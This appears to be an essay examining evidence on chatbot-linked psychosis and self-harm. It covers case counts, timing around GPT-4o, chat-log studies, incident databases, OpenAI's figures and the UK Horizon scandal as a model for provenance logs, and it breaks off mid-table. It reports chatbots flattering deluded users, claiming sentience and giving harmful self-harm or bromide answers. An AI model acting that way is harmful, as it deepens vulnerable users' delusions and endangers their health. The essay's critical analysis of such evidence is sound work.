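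An odds ratio for each estimate comes from dividing the odds of ChatGPT in the accounts (126 / 59) by the odds implied by its market share:

| Measure of ChatGPT's share | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide web traffic, mid-2025 | 76% | 0.7 |
| US web traffic, November 2025 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Worldwide web traffic, January 2026 | 64.6% | 1.2 |
| App market, January 2026 | 45.3% | 2.6 |

Depending on the measure used, ChatGPT looks anywhere from safer than average to more than twice as dangerous. Web traffic during the survey period is probably the best comparison, and 68% is close to ChatGPT's share of that traffic. Even if the 185 accounts were a random sample, the true figure could be between about 61% and 75%.

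The ideal comparison would be ChatGPT's share of long, personal conversations, but nobody outside the companies can measure that. These shares are an imperfect substitute because they count every visit, including those for homework and programming.

The accounts may also misstate or omit which chatbot was involved. ChatGPT appears in 58% of accounts from users but 79% of those from other people, a gap too large to be chance. Some relatives may have known only the most famous name or used "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot. The form for relatives also had tick boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, but relatives had to write in Gemini, Claude or Grok. At least 21 of the 185 accounts name none of the seven products that Morrin and colleagues list. If these 21 left the product out, removing them raises the odds ratio for US traffic from 1.1 to at least 1.7.

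Character.AI appears in 8% of accounts, a surprisingly high share given that only 3% of American adults in Pew's survey used it. But the two figures cover different age groups, since Pew surveyed only adults and 12 of the 95 users who reported their own experience were under 18. Character.AI's users may also spend more time in the kind of conversation that could do harm. The difference is worth investigating, but like the proportional reporting ratios used in drug safety, it is not a relative risk.

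### Did GPT-4o bring more cases?

Clinicians at Vanderbilt documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, points this out and calls GPT-4o "more sycophantic". The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in them if chatbot use had been constant, but use was growing very quickly.

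A rough calculation in user-months shows how much difference this makes. One user-month is one person using ChatGPT for one month. *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) reports 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024. Fortune (2025) reports 300 million in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT has hit 800M weekly active users* (Bellan, 2025) gives 500 million at the end of March 2025, nearly 700 million in August and 800 million in October. The count passed 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

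| Period | Weekly users at start and end | User-months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to November 2023 | 0 to 100 million | 0.6 billion |
| November 2023 to mid-May 2024 | 100 to 163 million | 0.8 billion |
| *GPT-4o released* | | |
| Mid-May to December 2024 | 163 to 300 million | 1.5 billion |
| December 2024 to October 2025 | 300 to 800 million | 5.6 billion |
| October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 5.2 billion |

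About 12.3 of the 13.7 billion user-months, or 90%, came after the release. If every user-month carried the same risk, we would expect about 25 of the 28 cases to have come after the release, and the actual number was 24.

The calculation assumes that use grew in a straight line between the published figures, starting from zero in December 2022, and stayed at 900 million after February 2026. But ChatGPT became popular within weeks of its launch, and assuming 100 million users from the start lowers the expected share to 86%, the same as the observed share. The calculation also assumes that Vanderbilt's patients took up ChatGPT at the same pace as the rest of the world, that other chatbots grew equally fast, and that the average user's hours didn't change. Americans may have adopted ChatGPT earlier than most, which would lower the expected share further.

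Growth in use is enough to explain the timing, but GPT-4o may still have raised the risk. If the release had doubled the risk per user-month, the expected number of later cases would have risen only from about 25 to 26.5, because almost all the use came after the release. With 28 cases, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in risk of about three-quarters to a rise of more than two and a half times.

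Comparing the periods before and after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 is also a poor test of that model specifically. More than half of the user-months since then came after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Only 15 of the 28 records mention ChatGPT, and a clinician's note gives the date a patient was seen but not the model they had used.

Eighty-six of the Human Line Project's accounts gave a start date for the harm, and most of those dates fell within a narrower period, from April to September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April, the same month that ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations. The memory feature could fit a six-month rise better than the update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. But the survey only opened in August 2025, so people may have mostly reported recent events. Newspapers also began covering such cases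 that spring and summer, which may have led readers to see their own experiences in the same way.

### What the chat logs add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many of these people came from the Human Line Project, so the sample isn't independent of the 185 accounts, and some people may be in both. Harrison Dupré reported on the study in March 2026 in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

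Moore and colleagues drew up 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots often restated a user's idea and then said the idea had grand implications. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have feelings. One person started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

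The researchers checked 560 of the model's labels by hand. The labels matched the human majority 78% of the time, but agreement was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year before the researchers began recruiting in September 2025, so anyone who used ChatGPT heavily during that time would have many GPT-4o chats, whether or not they had delusions. Its larger share is therefore not strong evidence against it. The researchers couldn't estimate which model nine of the 19 people had used, and they say they don't have enough data to conclude that GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ. They also found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations.

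The study most needs a comparison group. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, and had none from heavy users who stayed well. If the chatbots flattered those people just as often, sycophancy alone wouldn't explain who became delusional. The same problem affects one of the paper's most striking results, that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to make them. Moore told Harrison Dupré that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

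### Illness first, chatbot second

Psychosis usually develops gradually. Before a diagnosis, people may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and start to see special meaning in ordinary events. These changes could lead someone to talk to a chatbot at night. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers", which she thinks makes them vulnerable to chatbots. Their search for answers also means that the illness could cause the chatbot use, which epidemiologists call reverse causation.

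Reverse causation can produce a large association even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose 20% of healthy people use chatbots for hours a day. Among patients, 20% also did so a year before diagnosis, but 40% did in the final month before it, as they searched for explanations. Asking about the final month would give an odds ratio of (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.2 / 0.8), or 2.7, while asking about use a year before diagnosis would give 1. But chatbots might also worsen an illness that has already begun, so leaving out the final month could hide part of a real effect. Investigators would need to report both results.

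Growing awareness can create a false trend in a similar way. The number of Danish notes mentioning chatbots rose, which Østergaard, in Aarhus University's *New research*, attributes partly to staff knowing more about the technology. If the share of clinicians who ask about chatbots rose from 5% to 20%, the number of recorded cases would quadruple with no change in patients. Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, so they were presumably paying more attention by then. That would raise the expected share of cases after GPT-4o's release above the 90% predicted from growth in use alone.

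The records also miss many patients. Neither hospital system questioned patients systematically about chatbots, and a patient who thinks the chatbot is their only ally has good reason not to mention it. Even a patient who admits to using one may keep the conversation private. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats these private conversations as missing clinical evidence. A note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about his mission" doesn't show whether ChatGPT proposed the mission, praised it or tried to talk him out of it. Shah and Morrin recommend asking patients which models they use, what they use them for and how often.

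### How seriously to take the signal

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, proposed in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Clinicians hadn't yet published any cases, so he can't have based the idea on them. Users and especially their relatives then began writing to him, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and he called on clinicians to publish case reports as a first step.

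Østergaard acknowledges that his Danish data don't prove causation, but he believes the 38 patients are only the "tip of the iceberg". His explanation is that chatbots tend to validate what users believe, which is dangerous when the belief is a delusion. Experiments on flattery and tests with delusional prompts support parts of this explanation. He argues that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should already be cautious, and that governments should regulate chatbots instead of leaving companies to judge their own products.

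One reason to doubt that chatbots cause delusions is that people had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of a schizophrenic delusion about an "influencing machine", with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. If delusions have always incorporated new technology, some patients would now be talking about AI even if chatbots were harmless. Vanderbilt's records support this, since as many patients had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use as had AI psychosis. Pierre and colleagues say the media coverage may be partly a moral panic. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, acknowledges that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion.

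Sceptics are right that none of these datasets shows a rise in the number of people who become psychotic, and some patients might have become ill at the same time without a chatbot. But a chatbot can do serious harm without causing the illness. A patient whose delusion hardens because ChatGPT keeps agreeing with it may stop taking medication or wait longer to see a doctor. The chat logs and case reports are reasonable evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often.

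Some decisions also need more evidence than others. A psychiatrist can sensibly advise someone with schizophrenia not to discuss their suspicions with a chatbot all night, because the advice does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Blaming one company's model for hundreds of illnesses requires comparisons that nobody has yet made.

### A cohort study that could decide

Shah and Morrin call for long-term studies of whole populations. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to later events such as hospital admissions. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records. Both approaches would fill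 gaps in the evidence, but to estimate how much chatbots raise the risk, researchers also need data on people who stay well.

Researchers could recruit a large group of young adults without psychosis and follow them for several years. At the start, they would measure sleep, drug use, loneliness, family history and any mild psychotic symptoms. Participants would report their sleep regularly and allow access to account records showing which models they used, when and for how long. Psychiatrists unaware of participants' chatbot use would diagnose psychotic episodes using criteria that don't mention AI.

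How large would the study have to be? The number of episodes needed for 80% power is roughly

episodes = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p × (1 − p) × (ln RR)²]

where *p* is the share of participants who are heavy users, RR is the true relative risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 20% heavy users, the study needs about 102 episodes to detect a doubling of risk and 298 to detect a 50% increase. The number of people required then depends on how common psychosis is among them:

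| Participants | Yearly risk without heavy use | Person-years for RR = 2 | Person-years for RR = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 30 in 100,000 | 283,000 | 903,000 |
| People with early warning signs | 10 in 100 | 850 | 2,700 |

The 10% risk is an assumption, but the contrast would be large with any realistic figure. A study of people with early warning signs could follow a few hundred participants for two years. It would answer the question for the group that most worries Sheffield and Østergaard, but it would not show whether chatbots can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Only the larger study could show that, and it would need to follow about 57,000 people for five years even if heavy use doubled the risk.

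The timing of use would help separate the explanations. If heavy use predicted psychosis only when it occurred in the last few weeks before diagnosis, reverse causation would be the likely reason. If heavy use still predicted psychosis a year later, among people whose sleep and mood had been similar at the start, chatbots would be a much more plausible cause. Researchers could then compare products and versions, which would take more participants because those comparisons exclude people who don't use chatbots.

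A randomised trial within the high-risk group would be stronger still. Researchers could offer half the participants a less sycophantic setting, or help with limiting late-night use, while the rest carried on as before. Because assignment would be random, reverse causation could not explain any difference between the two groups. Some people would refuse the offer and others would cut down without it, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit.

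## Counting self-harm conversations: what incident databases can and cannot measure

A cohort study takes years, so people who want to know now whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous often look at lists of reported incidents. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. These lists are useful for finding examples of harm, but the count can rise for several reasons. For self-harm, the count is so incomplete that researchers have had to estimate the trend mostly from figures published by OpenAI.

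### Three reasons for a rising count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents combines three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

In this invented example, reports rise from 10 to 40 in four different ways:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
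|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| More use | 40 million | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| More harm per use | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 10 | 40% | 40 |
| Much more use of a safer product | 80 million | 5 | 10% | 40 |

Probably only a tiny share of self-harm conversations is reported. Before a case can enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, blame it on AI and tell a journalist or contributor. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture dramatic harms to English-speaking people most often. A chatbot's bad answer to a lonely person will rarely make the news unless that person dies and the family finds the conversation.

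The databases' methods also affect the count. As of 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, so its growth depends partly on how much time a few people have to submit reports. The OECD monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so it may count the same death again if the family sues months later.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 matching US entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

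In the other database, the number of matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for almost all of that increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's decision to publish a figure looked like a large increase in harm.

### A structured question

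To separate use from harm, Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a question with four parts:

| Part | In the self-harm example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year, here 2024 and 2025 |

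The risk event is a bad answer, not an injury.

An analyst then estimates the exposure (the number of such conversations) and the harm (the number with a bad answer) for each year, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. The first three are direct measurement from an authoritative source, estimates pieced together from partial sources, and expert judgement. In the fourth, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts disagree or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. For example, Mengesha and colleagues didn't classify the trend in wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition because they had only a handful of documented cases a year and no count of searches by state and local police.

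The two trends together place the problem in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm labeled "mitigating" can still grow in total if use rises faster than the risk per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that this is happening with self-harm conversations.

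### Rebuilding the estimate

They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%, to scale up the count to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

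The second figure can hardly be a count of people. The US has about 260 million adults, and Pew's survey found that only about half of them use chatbots. Scaling up by traffic double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the 18% may also be too high.

Next, they assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, and refers to users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired answer. Drawing straight lines between the user figures closely reproduces their totals:

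| Period | Conversations | Undesired answers | Conversations with an undesired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

Exposure roughly tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million conversations, while harm rose by about two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

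### How much of this comes from OpenAI

The 0.15% figure does not affect that fall, because it multiplies every row of the table. If the true figure were 0.05%, there would have been about 4 million conversations in 2025, and if it were 0.45%, about 37 million, but harm per conversation would still fall from 60% to 33%. The fall comes from the "undesired answers" column, which Mengesha and colleagues took from OpenAI's tests, so it is largely an input to their estimate rather than something they found by counting harms.

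OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Real conversations probably go wrong much less often than 60% of the time, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million could be far too high. If they went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals would be 240,000 bad answers in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

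The size of the improvement also depends on which test one uses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August and 3 October 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for both on a harder set of tests:

| OpenAI's measurement for self-harm and suicide | Comparison | Fall in undesired answers |
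|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | 23% to 9% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 answers | October GPT-5 with GPT-4o | By 52% |
| Estimate from real use | After the new model and other safeguards | By about 65% |
| Harder tests, user expresses intent | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | None (10.7% both times) |
| Harder tests, user asks for instructions | October GPT-5 with August GPT-5 | 14.2% to 5.7% |

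Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that undesired answers fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October model, much more than the 52% the clinicians found. If we use 52% instead, and generously assume that the August model was already as good as the October one, harm per conversation in 2025 comes to 42%, not 33%.

They also applied OpenAI's scores to every other company's chatbot. This is a strong assumption, because experiments with delusional prompts have found large differences between companies. If ChatGPT had 65% of the conversations and its competitors still gave undesired answers 60% of the time, the figure for 2025 would be 43%, or 49% using the clinicians' result as well. With both changes, the figure still falls over time, but by about a fifth instead of nearly half.

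Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the data come mainly from one company and that treating all users alike may obscure differences among them. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are more likely to use character apps such as Character.AI. An average based mostly on adults using ChatGPT could hide a growing problem on those apps.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, 0.15% of about 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people a week. The 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania is 560,000 people, some of whom are also in the first group. These are OpenAI's best estimates, and it says they may change materially as its methods improve.

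Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, and nearly half of them will be false alarms. If its false alarm rate doubles to 0.14%, the share of users flagged rises to 0.22% even though the users haven't changed. Comparing OpenAI's figures from different years is therefore risky unless the company used the same detector each time.

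The 0.15% figure, like the 0.07% figure, includes people regardless of what caused their distress. Some of them may have got help because ChatGPT suggested a crisis line.

### Where the 31.6% comes from

Mengesha and colleagues report probabilities of 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable. To calculate these, they assigned each estimate an uncertainty factor. The factor for harm is 2, so the true number of bad answers in 2025, estimated at 4 million, should lie between 2 million and 8 million with 95% confidence. The factor for exposure is 1.5. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and checked which category each set fell into.

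Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. To penalize disagreement about the direction, the framework classifies only the difference between the first two shares, roughly 82% − 14% = 68%, and labels the remaining 31.6% unclassifiable. That 31.6% mostly reflects disagreement among the draws, so it is not the probability that nothing changed.

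The uncertainty factors are rough guesses, and the result is sensitive to them: with a factor of 4 for harm, mitigating drops to about 31% and unclassifiable rises to about 57%. The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and mostly cancel out, whereas an error in the test scores would change the trend directly. A single factor for harm does not distinguish between these errors.

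### Driverless cars, where companies have to report

The same method works better for driverless cars because companies have to report their crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports to the US road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. They put the probability that this trend is "mitigating" at 91%.

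The mileage is partly guesswork. The 2025 figure was scaled up from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, well below 9.4. The crash data come from real events that companies reported rather than from test scores.

California requires more reporting than most places. A company testing driverless cars there must report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year, or face penalties. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to check how much someone could learn from the news alone.

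One study of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, found that news reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. The study's fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late articles must account for much of that average. Even so, an investigator looking at last month's incidents would miss many that reporters hadn't yet covered.

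Monthly counts of news-based incidents and reported collisions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20, so a delay between them doesn't explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the news data and once using the collision reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

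The clearest example is from October 2023, when the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California dropped to almost zero, but the news-based count was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Although the rise was small enough to be chance, someone relying on the news would have had no sign that Cruise's collisions had dropped.

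This comparison is slightly unfair to the database because it also includes incidents outside California and Teslas with a human driver. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the individual reports can do better than a formula. They set aside the Teslas and identified the arrival of Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's departure. However, they already knew this history, and they acknowledge that these events changed how many cars were on the road, not how safe each car was.

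California's records also help with attribution. Each company reports its own crashes and miles, so an investigator can calculate each company's crash rate. To do the same for chatbots, an investigator would need each company's number of self-harm conversations and an independent check of a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

### Reddit as an early warning

Social media posts can appear much sooner than news reports. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 as being about AI-related harm or distress and sorted them into 12 broad categories. The computing cost about $3,500, so a regulator or charity could afford to repeat it every month.

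About 8,500 of the posts described grief over losing an AI companion. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises followed changes at Character.AI. Rowe and colleagues could see the effects of these changes within days.

This is one of the few cases in which public data point to a particular version. Users made that possible because they knew what had changed and named it in their posts. They could hardly have done the same for the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI hadn't announced. People whose delusions a chatbot is reinforcing may not think anything is wrong. A surge in posts about grief also doesn't show how many people became ill.

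Two researchers checked 50 of the 575,000 posts that the language model had flagged and found that 35 were about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the flagged posts may not belong. They also checked 50 posts the model had rejected and found one that it should have flagged. From these checks, Rowe and colleagues report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample. But the sample had equal numbers of flagged and rejected posts, while the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it flagged. If it was wrong about one in 50 of all the posts it rejected, it missed around 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of the total.

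The choice of forums could exaggerate the growth in complaints. Rowe and colleagues picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back 18 months. This favours forums where complaints had recently increased over those where they had declined. Rowe and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

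The people most affected by self-harm may be the least likely to post about it on Reddit. Reddit posts are therefore best used like disproportionality in drug reports, to decide what to investigate next. A sudden cluster of posts about one chatbot's answers to suicidal users would be a good reason to test that chatbot the same week, even if half the posts turned out to be wrong.

### Why a trend rarely identifies a model

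Incident data are more useful for answering the question of excess than those of causation and attribution. With a good measure of use, they can show whether harm per use is rising or falling, as they do for driverless cars. But even if the rate falls by half, it may still be far above the rate without AI. The self-harm estimate can't show an excess because it has no such baseline. It can't show causation either, because it counts answers and doesn't follow what happened to the people who received them.

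Attributing harm to one model is harder still. Mengesha and colleagues assumed the same rate of undesired answers for every company, so their estimates can't show whether one product gives such answers more often than another. Their yearly totals also hide differences between versions. They applied the same 60% to every month from January 2024 to July 2025, a period that covers the models before GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself and the faulty April update. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a problem that appears and disappears within one period. The incident databases name products, but ChatGPT's popularity distorts their counts, as it does counts from clinics.

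OpenAI can compare versions directly. Before releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it gave the new models to some users and measured undesired answers in real conversations. For self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant did about as well as the October version of GPT-5, but with low statistical confidence. For psychosis and mania, the new model's score on OpenAI's tests fell from 94% to 88%, but real conversations suggested a slight improvement, again with low confidence.

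The uncertainty is unsurprising because these conversations are rare. Suppose two versions each have a million users for a week, 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation, and the model answers badly in 5% of those conversations. Each version would give about 75 bad answers, and OpenAI could reliably detect a difference only if one version gave about 40% fewer. A longer test would detect smaller differences but leave more people using the worse version. An outside investigator can't run this comparison without the company's records of who had which version.

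## The records that attribution needs: Horizon, chatbot logs and the law

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that his blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum. He hallucinated, tried to escape from the hospital, and recovered over three weeks.

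His doctors had good evidence that bromide caused the psychosis, because they measured it in his blood and his symptoms improved as his body cleared it. They knew much less about ChatGPT's part, because they had no access to the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but gave no health warning. So that version could have misled him, but the doctors don't report testing 4.0 this way. Eichenberger and colleagues also thought that what he had read about swapping chloride for bromide was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If he had asked about cleaning, the answer may have been reasonable.

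A transcript with a version label would have settled most of this. Sub-postmasters in Britain needed years to get the equivalent records for Horizon, an accounting system, and those records changed the outcome of their case.

### Sub-postmasters who thought they were alone

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract, often alongside a shop. From about 2000, the Post Office had them use Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, to record every transaction and calculate how much cash and stock a branch should have. If money seemed to be missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. GIJN's *How ‘Underestimated’ Journalists Exposed the Massive UK Post Office Scandal* describes Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a village of 600 people and was always told that she was the only one having problems. Her apparent shortfall reached £36,000, and she ended up with a criminal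 record.

Alan Bates, another sub-postmaster, wrote to the magazine *Computer Weekly* in 2004. An editor kept his letter in mind but didn't run a story on one person's experience. In 2008 Lee Castleton told the magazine a similar story, and the next year it published seven cases. That November, 30 former sub-postmasters met in a village hall, according to JFSA, the campaign group Bates founded. JFSA's website helped more of them find one another, but in 2022 the group was still hearing from people who hadn't known about the court cases.

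The seven published cases all involved Horizon, but every other branch used it too, so this was weak evidence against Horizon. There were also no branches without Horizon to provide a baseline rate of shortfalls.

Individual bugs were also so rare that the sub-postmasters they affected were unlikely to find each other. One bug, named after the Dalmellington branch, caused errors in recording cash deliveries at 88 branches between 2010 and 2015. If Britain had about 12,000 branches, that is 0.7% of them, and a sub-postmaster who phoned ten others at random would have had a 93% chance of finding nobody with the same problem.

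### What the error logs showed

Fujitsu could see the connection more easily. Its support staff opened a record, called a PEAK, when a problem came in. If they recognised the fault, they linked the PEAK to an entry in the Known Error Log. Complaints from branches that had no contact with each other could therefore carry the same reference number. In 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one bug had "been around for years".

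In April 2016, lawyers for a group of sub-postmasters preparing to sue the Post Office asked for the log. The judge in the case, Fraser (2019), describes in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* how the Post Office's solicitors first questioned whether the log existed, then called it irrelevant, and later said it was outside the Post Office's control because it belonged to Fujitsu. Relying on information from Fujitsu, the Post Office's barrister told the court that the log contained things like a printer that worked if you kicked it, which was badly wrong. The Post Office's contract gave it a right to Fujitsu's records, and it eventually conceded that it controlled the log.

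In October 2017, the same barrister had suggested getting round the dispute by letting the IT experts inspect the log. The sub-postmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, read it at Fujitsu's premises. He found it highly relevant, and its entries led him to the PEAKs. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 PEAKs in September 2018, two weeks before the experts' reports were due. It disclosed another 5,000 entries from the error log after the trial.

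Before the litigation, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs. By the end of the trial, its own expert accepted 11. The judgment's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists 29 problems: 15 in the original Horizon, 12 in the online version that replaced it in 2010, and two in both. Fraser found that several of these had not affected branch accounts, and the number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look for them. But he concluded that both versions had posed a material risk of false shortfalls and that a later version, introduced in 2017, was far more robust, in effect finding that the risk differed by version.

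Fraser also checked the logs against what sub-postmasters remembered. One, Mr Latif, described moving £2,000 between two terminals and seeing it vanish from the system. The Post Office replied that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the procedure. Fraser believed Latif, whose experience closely resembled the Dalmellington bug. He reached the same conclusions about Horizon whether he started from the witnesses' evidence or the experts'.

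This is almost the reverse of the tryptophan investigation, in which investigators identified the manufacturer by comparing users but nobody identified the harmful chemical. Fraser had no unexposed branches to compare, but he had engineers' descriptions of the faults. He didn't decide in this judgment how much of each person's shortfall Horizon had caused. A public inquiry is still investigating the system's whole history. In July 2026, its chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that five of the six volumes of his report were still to come.

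The logs were incomplete and sometimes misleading. Fujitsu staff sometimes ruled out user error in a PEAK and then closed it with a misleading code. They could also change branch accounts remotely without telling the sub-postmaster. *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, which the inquiry has published, notes that Fujitsu had no logs of this access before 2009, and from then until 2015 recorded only when staff logged on and off. Sub-postmasters could see their own transaction records for only 42 days, later 60.

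A chatbot company may have no equivalent of Horizon's Known Error Log for the harms psychiatrists worry about. An engineer who examined Horizon's figures could see that they were wrong. But a flattering reply to a deluded user involves no such malfunction, and the user may even give it a thumbs-up. Investigators would therefore need records of ordinary conversations as well as of known faults.

### A minimum provenance log

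A provenance log records which model version produced an output, when, and under what settings. Tracing harm to users requires at least six fields. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Build 417, not just "GPT-5" | GPT-5 behaved very differently in August and October 2025 under the same name |
| Time | 26 April 2025, 23:14 | Investigators must know whether use came before symptoms |
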